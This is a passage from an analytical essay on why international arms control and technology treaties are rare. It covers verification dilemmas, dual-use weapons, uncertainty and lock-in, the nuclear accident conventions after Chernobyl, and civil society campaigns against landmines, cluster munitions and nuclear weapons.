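where *S* is the most that A can offer B as a reward and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under punishment. Suppose λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so A has to detect at least 62.5% of failed attempts to deter B.

If satellites and spies can detect cheating often enough to deter B, the two states need no inspections. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who may also learn how B defends its bases while they look for banned weapons. This makes attacking or outbuilding B more attractive to A. Suppose the most a deal could give A without driving B away is 15, and an attack would bring A 5 + 20τ, where τ is the detection rate. A then keeps the deal only if τ is no higher than 50%. Deterring B takes a rate of at least 62.5%, and inspections that thorough would reveal enough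 to make A break the deal, so no level of inspection works. If inspectors learned less about B's defences and an attack brought A only 5 + 10τ, any detection rate of 62.5% or more would support a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because one side could allow enough inspection for the other to be certain of noticing any violation. In their account, fear of cheating therefore prevents agreement only when the inspections needed to detect it would make the inspected state less secure.

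### Evidence from three periods

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also endanger the inspected state's security. It tests this on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could see them, so the naval treaties could do without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain resisted them at home because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend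 it.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar effort succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. Negotiators devised a narrower system for the 1987 treaty banning these missiles. At one production plant, for instance, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

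The Soviet leadership had also changed in 1985, and the new leaders concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. This makes it hard to tell how much the sensor contributed to the success. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to such changes. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

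Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The agency responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to him, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security or residences. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

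This is good evidence that inspections threatened Saddam. The claim that war would otherwise have been avoided is weaker, because a government that wanted him gone might not have accepted a deal that kept him in power.

The model also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and how quickly arming would succeed. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it through a treaty, with fewer resources than arming would take. This holds if both sides agree about who would win the race, but in 1946 they did not. Inspection was also a serious obstacle then, so both problems help explain why they reached no agreement.

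Another criticism is that states may not respond to violations even when they detect them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, better inspections would deter less than the model predicts. A more optimistic analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

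### When civilian and military uses look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they ask which kinds of overlap prevent agreement. They classify each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors are likely to see other secrets.

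The study covers all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. The study rates each case and examines the history of negotiations, including declassified government documents, for signs that either problem shaped the outcome.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
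| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections inside the plants. States could tolerate these inspections because nuclear technology is not widely used. The plants are few and isolated, and a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

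Arms control in space became harder as the technology developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and both armed forces and companies relied on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, but the United States refused. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Poor relations cannot fully explain the failure, since the same two governments agreed on missile inspections in 1987.

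The study covers far more technologies than most, but its individual histories are easier to trust than any general law drawn from them. It relies on its authors' own ratings of the technologies, and one category contains only two cases. A technology may also lack a treaty because few states wanted one. Motor vehicles, for example, are among the five cases with hardly any agreements, and few governments have wanted to give up trucks. The study reduces this problem by leaving out components such as microprocessors, whose inclusion would have made its results look stronger.

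Coe and Vaynman credited the 1972 missile agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe later stressed that the Soviet Union had begun to put military missiles in silos that looked nothing like its space launch sites. Both changes happened between the failed talks and the successful ones, so it is not clear from the record how much each contributed to the agreement.

### Chemical and biological weapons

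Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Civilian and military chemistry are hard to tell apart, but armies used chemical weapons for only a few purposes. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the inspections therefore threatened trade secrets more than defence secrets.

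American chemical companies helped solve that problem. They tested inspections in their own plants and pressed for rules that let a site protect confidential information. They also had a commercial reason to want the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, much as the ozone treaty did. The industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

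Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk.

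Both complaints had some basis. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence quickly, whereas a military stockpile of chemical weapons usually weighs many tonnes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether an enemy could do so unnoticed. The project showed how hard detection would be, and it was also the kind of secret that visits might have exposed. Drug companies had valuable processes to protect and did not face the threat to their exports that chemical producers did.

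Technology explains only part of the difference. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, who were vice-president and defence secretary in 2001, had opposed the chemical treaty in 1997. European governments, whose companies also had secrets to protect, were willing to accept the biological protocol. A different American administration might have kept negotiating, though probably for weaker inspections than the chemical treaty has.

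### Bargaining harder over a treaty that will last

Even if both sides want a treaty and can check compliance, they may disagree over its terms. When the rivals in the opening example both expect the follower to catch up in five years, each would accept either treaty, but the leader prefers the freeze and the follower prefers equal limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces the idea of this tension between shared gains and the wish for the best terms to the economist Thomas Schelling.

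In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon accepted Keohane's observation that states cheat less when they expect to keep dealing with each other. But he showed that the same expectation makes the terms of a long agreement matter more, which gives each state more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose two states are choosing between two versions of a treaty, each favouring a different state. Either version would give the favoured state benefits worth 6 a year and the other state 4, and the rule will matter for *T* years from now. A state that accepts the worse version today gets 4*T*. If it waits *w* years and the other side then gives in, it gets 6(*T* − *w*), so waiting is better if *w* is less than a third of *T*. That limit is one year for a rule that matters for three years, and ten years for one that matters for thirty.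 If both sides reason this way, they can spend years without a treaty that both want.

Slow talks are therefore an unreliable sign of how much states want an agreement. A state that expects to be bound for decades may bargain stubbornly because it takes the treaty seriously. This argument fits the 1946 talks poorly, because each side seems to have preferred no agreement to any terms the other might have accepted. It fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty better. Non-nuclear states such as Italy and West Germany did not want to accept an inferior status permanently, so the negotiators gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. Members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

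Koremenos found that states use fixed-term agreements more often under uncertainty. Fearon's argument suggests another reason to use them, which is that a short agreement gives each side less reason to bargain hard over its terms. But each side also has less to lose by cheating as the end approaches, and if the follower has caught up by then, the two sides will have to bargain again from different positions.

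## How uncertainty and accidents change the timing of demand

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control atomic energy in 1946, but both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years later. By then, governments knew far more about nuclear technology and had invested far more in it. David Collingridge described the general problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

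In *A theory of international technology regulation*, the political scientist Florian Rabitz extends the dilemma to agreements between states. Early on, governments are unsure what a technology will do, whether engineers can make it work and whether it will be profitable, so they disagree about what a rule would be worth. The few states that have the technology expect most of the benefits, while the others mainly see the risks. For example, countries with strong agricultural biotechnology firms tend to want rules that do not hinder exports of genetically modified food, while countries without such firms tend to want precautionary rules. States therefore settle for nonbinding declarations and guidelines.

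Both obstacles shrink as knowledge accumulates and the technology spreads, so binding rules become easier to agree on. But by then, investments, firms and habits have grown up around the technology and made its rules hard to change (lock-in). The early guidelines add to lock-in because negotiators start from the existing text. Rabitz therefore expects voluntary rules to become binding while requiring much the same conduct as before, which means they gain no depth in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

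Some invented numbers show how the two processes interact. A treaty can reduce a technology's harm only as far as states will agree to and can still afford.

| Years since introduction | Reduction states would agree to | Reduction they could still afford | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

With these numbers, the best time to negotiate is in the middle. If lock-in came faster and states could manage only a 15% reduction after 20 years, they would gain very little by waiting.

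### Nuclear power and synthetic biology

Rabitz uses nuclear power as the example of a mature technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary safety standards in 1978, and states later turned many such texts into treaties. A 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material from theft gave legal force to IAEA recommendations from the 1970s. Conventions on accidents, reactor safety and waste followed a similar course in the 1980s and 1990s.

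The nuclear rules did harden without changing much, but it is less clear that lock-in was the reason. States concluded binding conventions on liability for nuclear damage in 1960 and 1963, when the industry was young and the theory predicts guidelines. The conventions capped what a reactor's operator would have to pay after an accident, which suited the states that were building reactors. The legal scholar Menno Kamminga, whom Rabitz cites, argues that the later rules are weak because governments modelled them on the industry's preferences. Lock-in makes an industry larger and harder to oppose, but a well-organised industry can also weaken rules when a technology is new. Nuclear capacity has not evened out much between countries either. Reactors were operating in 32 countries in 2024, but half of the reactors were in China, France and the United States.

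Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is an example of an emerging technology. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the field without agreeing on specific rules, and decisions under the biodiversity convention mostly repeat existing commitments. Research is concentrated in China and a few industrialised countries. The United States has resisted international rules that would weaken its companies' patents or require burdensome risk assessments, while countries with little capacity have asked for access to the technology or protection from it.

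These positions match the theory's predictions, but the two early obstacles may not be equally important. *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation* (Rabitz, 2019), an earlier article by the same author, found that gaps in knowledge explained the failure to update biotechnology rules better than states' interests did. The timing of one precedent also fits the theory less well. Governments adopted a binding protocol on trade in living genetically modified organisms in 2000, only a few years after farmers began planting such crops widely. The United States, the leading producer, did not join, so the split between leading states and others affected which states joined more than when the treaty was adopted.

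Both cases also depend on the assumption that states would have adopted stronger rules without uncertainty or lock-in, which nobody can observe. The ozone treaty is the clearest exception to the second half of the theory. Manufacturers had been using CFCs for more than fifty years by 1987, yet governments required deep cuts and later a phase-out because substitutes had made the change affordable. Rabitz allows for differences between technologies, and it seems safest to treat lock-in as an obstacle that varies between them rather than one that grows steadily with age.

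### When not knowing who will win makes agreement easier

Uncertainty can also help negotiators. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people agree more readily on fair rules when they can't predict how the rules will affect them. This "veil of uncertainty" resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) explains that people behind Rawls's veil don't know their own role in society, whereas people behind the veil of uncertainty do, but find it hard to tell how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

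Suppose two states are choosing between a fair rule worth 5 to each and a biased rule worth 9 to whichever state ends up ahead and nothing to the other. A state that is sure it will lead insists on the biased rule. A state that sees an even chance of leading prefers the fair rule, because the biased one is worth only 4.5 to it on average. The biased rule becomes more attractive once a state puts its chance of leading above 5/9, or about 56%. If each state puts its own chance at 70%, both hold out for the biased rule, even though their true chances can't add up to more than 100%.

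The veil argument concerns uncertainty about who will win, while Rabitz focuses mostly on uncertainty about what the technology will do. A government can be sure that it leads but have no idea how dangerous the technology is. It then faces both of the early obstacles, with no uncertainty about its own position to offset them. Conversely, every country with reactors knows roughly what a meltdown does but not whether the next one will be at home or upwind, so each has reason to want a duty to warn the neighbours.

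Brennan and Buchanan expected lasting rules to be easier to agree on, because nobody can foresee their own position decades ahead. Fearon expected states to bargain harder over lasting rules. The two views are compatible, since Fearon's states know which terms favour them. Uncertainty therefore probably helps agreement most before anyone has a clear lead, which for many technologies is also before most governments are paying attention.

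### An experiment with an uncertain danger threshold

A third uncertainty is how much restraint is enough to avoid a disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested its effect in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (PNAS, 2012), in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy. Ten groups played each version of the game.

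| Threshold (chips) | Loss to each player | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because a single player defected. Players who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more on average but bought only about half as many chips.

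This is because a known threshold makes each player's share decisive. If the other nine have bought 135 chips, a player who buys the last 15 spends €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids losing €15. Uncertainty about the loss hardly changes this, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the share costs. The players are in a coordination game and only need to agree on the obvious contribution of 15 chips each.

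When the threshold is unknown, no single chip is decisive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment included, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one benefits the group at the buyer's expense. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best by buying 200 chips but each player would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

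The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty is too much. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 to its buyer, which is more than €1 only when *w* is below about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line: 40% of groups avoided the loss when the range was 145 to 155, but none did when it was 140 to 160.

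Real warnings usually arrive after governments have been negotiating for years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this in a ten-round game with 40 groups of six. Some groups knew from the start that the contribution threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was narrower. The table shows how many groups had contributed at least $120 by the end.

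| Information about the threshold | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|
| Known from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but only 20% of the groups that received it paid the $132 that would have made them safe. With only ten groups in each version, the rise in the success rate was not statistically significant.

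These experiments isolate a mechanism that would be almost impossible to isolate in a real negotiation, but they can't show how strongly it affects governments. The players were equal, anonymous and risking small sums. They had no industries lobbying them and could not restrict trade with defectors, as the ozone treaty's members could. They also knew that a threshold existed, how likely each value was and that the loss would be worth preventing, all of which governments dispute. The finding that uncertain damage doesn't reduce cooperation is therefore the least likely to apply to governments, since a government that thinks the damage may be trivial has no reason to coordinate.

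### Five months from Chernobyl to two treaties

Accidents can give governments information that studies could not, and they make it politically harder to do nothing. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of the Group of Seven, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also proposed an international warning system.

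After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, the IAEA's board agreed on 21 May to convene experts, who met in Vienna on 21 July and finished two draft conventions by 15 August. The agency's members adopted both at a special session on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on early notification of accidents entered into force a month later, and the one on assistance the following February.

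The drafters could work this fast because most of the text already existed. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Young, in *The politics of international regime formation*, also points to Hans Blix, the agency's head, who promoted the conventions.

The two 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents require little of the states that join. A government has to report an accident only if radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety, and it doesn't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A government that is asked for help has to say promptly whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. Neither convention requires states to make reactors safer.

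### Slower and weaker rules on reactor safety

States took much longer to agree on rules for preventing another accident. Governments had long treated reactor safety as a national responsibility, and those with other types of reactor could argue that Chernobyl's faults were peculiar to the Soviet design. Interest revived as the Soviet bloc collapsed and western governments worried about the old reactors in eastern Europe. An IAEA conference called for a safety convention in 1991, experts began drafting it in 1992, and states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

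The convention covers only civilian power stations on land, and it mostly turns existing technical principles into general duties. Members report on their own plants and question one another at review meetings. A government that cannot upgrade an unsafe reactor should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date. Rabitz sees the lack of a larger change after such a severe shock as evidence of lock-in. The cost of closing reactors that supplied much of a country's electricity is good evidence for that view, though governments' dislike of foreign oversight would have produced a similar text.

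After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the IAEA's members adopted a voluntary action plan within six months. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that upgrades to existing plants be guided by the same aim. The United States, which had about a hundred reactors, most of them decades old, was among the opponents. At a conference in February 2015, the parties failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The European Union had already put a similar objective into its own law in 2014, and Germany had decided within months of the accident to close its reactors. Some governments evidently wanted more safety after Fukushima, but they could get much of it without a treaty.

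### Which accidents create demand

The table compares these responses with what followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

| Response | Harm abroad | Agreement on the cause | Ready proposal | Cost to main nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines after Three Mile Island | Negligible | Good | No | Low |
| Two conventions five months after Chernobyl | Serious | Good: late warning | Yes | Low |
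| General safety convention eight years after Chernobyl | Serious | Limited: faults partly peculiar to one design | Partly | Low as adopted, high if strict |
| Declaration after Fukushima | Slight | Limited: many saw a local disaster | Yes, from 2013 | High for old reactors |

Harm across borders seems to have mattered most in creating demand for a treaty rather than for better domestic rules. The guidelines on reporting and assistance were voluntary until fallout from one country reached others. Governments then made similar rules binding within months. The burden on the main nuclear states seems to best explain how strict the rules became. Negotiators knew what to prohibit or require because the cause was clear, and they had a proposal ready, so they could act before public attention faded.

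This is a small sample from one industry, and the features are hard to separate. At Chernobyl, for example, late warning was both the most obvious failure and the easiest to correct. Still, the comparison suggests asking about more than how frightening an accident was, and the same questions apply to accidents involving other technologies, including the AI incidents of 2026.

A crisis can also reduce support for an existing treaty. Young gives the example of northern fur seals, whose numbers fell sharply in the 1980s. According to a widely held view, the decline contributed to the US decision not to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty on hunting the seals, because many American animal rights campaigners thought the treaty inadequate.

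### Banning blinding lasers before armies used them

States sometimes agree on a rule without waiting for a disaster. In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet used such weapons on any significant scale, but a Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the United States was developing several laser systems that could damage eyes.

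Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had brought experts together to study it. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. Governments faced neither problem with blinding lasers, because the effect of a laser on the retina was well understood and few armies or companies yet depended on the weapon.

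The leading military powers also gave up little under the protocol. It let them keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. It did not prohibit research or production, and it included no inspections. Portable blinding weapons would also have threatened the major powers' own soldiers once other armies and armed groups could buy them. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but it changed its policy in September 1995, a few weeks before the protocol was adopted, and soon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system.

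The protocol entered into force in 1998, and more than a hundred states have joined, including China, Russia and the United States. No army is known to have used the banned weapons widely since then. The protocol may have stopped governments from investing in them, or the weapons may never have been useful enough to justify the public revulsion. Armies have instead bought lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which the protocol allows.

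## How civil society campaigns create demand for treaties

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons conference that banned blinding lasers in 1995 also discussed anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Armies had relied on these mines for decades. Several governments wanted to keep them, and the conference worked by consensus, so in May 1996 it settled for tighter rules on the use of mines. Nineteen months later, 122 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

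When six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, few governments wanted a ban. Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) argues that the campaigners taught states a new view of their interests. Price chose landmines as a hard case for this argument because scholars had usually assumed that governments decide for themselves what their security requires.

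### From concern to treaty

Campaigners against landmines began by documenting harm. Red Cross surgeons were treating large numbers of mine victims in Cambodia and Afghanistan, many of them farmers and children injured after the fighting had moved on. In 1991 two human rights groups published a study of Cambodia that called for a ban. A widely quoted but rough estimate put deaths and injuries worldwide at about 26,000 a year, and no government had a better figure.

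Campaigners also shifted the argument over landmines from military need to humanitarian harm. While officials treated mines as a military question, defence ministries had the last word. The campaign attached its demand to rules that governments already accepted, a technique Price calls grafting. Those rules require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a buried mine cannot do. The Red Cross challenged the military case too, with a 1996 study of 26 conflicts which concluded that mines had been of limited use. Nuclear disarmament campaigners later copied the approach and, according to Project Ploughshares, moved the debate from deterrence to what the weapons do to people.

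Only governments can negotiate a treaty, so the campaign needed a core group of them. Belgium banned mines at home in 1995, and Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa were among the governments that drafted texts and hosted meetings. Canada and Norway probably gained diplomatic standing from this work more than safety from mines. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, the campaign's coordinator presents the treaty as proof that small and middle powers can work with civil society.

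The core group then left the forum where other states could block it. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and at the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty. The deadline made it harder to gain anything by waiting. In Fearon's account, states hold out because the other side may give in, but here the other states were going to sign anyway. Negotiators in Oslo in September 1997 could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

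Campaigners put pressure on governments that stayed out of the landmine treaty by shifting the burden of proof onto them, so that they had to explain in public why they still needed mines. Since 1999 the campaign has also published an annual report, the Landmine Monitor, which names the states that use or produce mines. This partly makes up for the treaty's lack of routine inspections. A government can hide a stockpile, but doctors and journalists can count the victims of mines in the ground. The treaty therefore avoided much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn too much about a country's defences.

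An invented example shows how a core group can change what other governments want. Ten states own a weapon. Three have no military use for it, five value it at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and two value it at 12 and 15. A government that keeps the weapon loses 1 in reputation for every other state that has given it up. If the three with no use for it give it up, the state that values it at 2 would lose 3 by keeping it, so it does better by following. The next state would then lose 4 by keeping it, so it follows too, and so do the next three, which brings the total to eight. The last two keep the weapon because they each lose only 8 by doing so. If the state that valued it at 2 had valued it at 3, no state would have had a clear reason to follow the core group.

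### Why some causes never get a campaign

Many harmful weapons never become the subject of a campaign. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter investigated why, using surveys, interviews and focus groups with campaign professionals. She found that a few well-placed organisations decide which issues get campaigns. For weapons, these include the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Smaller groups, donors and governments pay attention to the issues these organisations adopt and tend to ignore the rest.

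Staff at advocacy organisations consider how much harm a problem causes, but also whether it fits their mandate, who else is working on it, who is proposing it and whether they could win. Carpenter followed three proposals. Campaigners against the circumcision of infant boys got almost no hearing from the main human rights organisations. Those who wanted armies to compensate civilians harmed in lawful attacks did better. A small group of academics had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2009, but a large campaign formed only after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012.

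An organisation's influence is hard to separate from its judgement, since well-informed staff may simply be good at recognising promising causes. But Carpenter's findings imply that the absence of a campaign is weak evidence that a technology is safe. They also imply that the record of past campaigns looks better than it should, because the leading organisations screened out many of the causes they expected to lose.

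*Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause 2014) compares campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and identifies four factors in their success: uncertainty about policy, the chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Gatekeepers can supply the last two, but they have less control over whether governments are unsure of their policy. Nuclear-armed governments have been fairly sure of theirs.

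### Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners followed much the same steps twice more, first against cluster munitions. These weapons open in the air and scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In 2006 Israel fired huge numbers of them into southern Lebanon, and that November CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway started a separate process in February 2007, to finish by the end of 2008. States adopted the treaty text in Dublin in May 2008.

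Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted to negotiate a treaty banning the weapons, and 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign founded | 1992 | 2003 | 2007 |
| States adopted the treaty | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
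| Entry into force | 1999 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Parties | 166, before five left | 112 | 75 |
| Major possessors outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The landmine treaty requires members to immediately stop using, making and transferring mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear mined land within ten (ICBL-CMC, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025). Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The cluster munitions convention has similar duties, and Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, containing 179 million smaller bombs. It found no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring them after joining. Both treaties had depth for these states, by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because the states gave up weapons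 they owned.

It is harder to establish whether the treaties changed the behaviour of states outside them. The United States offers the best evidence on landmines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that after declining to join, it used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones and was the largest funder of mine clearance. It transferred none of the banned mines until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty cannot have started all of this restraint, because Congress had already suspended exports in 1992. It may have helped the restraint to last, since successive presidents kept reconsidering whether to join. But on 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo rescinding the previous administration's restrictions and letting American commanders deploy mines anywhere.

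Other non-members showed less restraint. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes extensive mine use by Russia and Myanmar. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that, by the campaign's latest count, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

Evidence that the convention on cluster munitions restrains states outside it is mixed. A few weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that from 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that leave many unexploded bombs, but it dropped the policy in 2017. Israel's last known manufacturer had stopped production by 2020, but Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has since resumed production under a contract with the US defence department. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster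 munitions, according to Handicap International (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) says that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

The nuclear treaty has had the least visible effect on the states it was meant to change. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026 (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, carried by WPXI). Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign, still claimed some influence. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had extended compensation to people harmed by its own. The timing makes her claim plausible, but both measures concern past tests, not current arsenals. South Africa's foreign minister pointed out that his country built nuclear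 weapons and then destroyed them (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026), but it did so by the early 1990s, long before the treaty.

### Campaigns or cheap promises

A sceptic would say that these campaigns won commitments only from governments that had little to lose by signing, either because the weapon was not very useful or because they did not own it.

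The nuclear treaty fits this view well. None of its members has nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire them. The treaty also bans members from hosting another state's nuclear weapons or helping with prohibited activities, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. That would be a large concession for NATO countries that host American bombs or rely on American nuclear protection, and no NATO country has joined.

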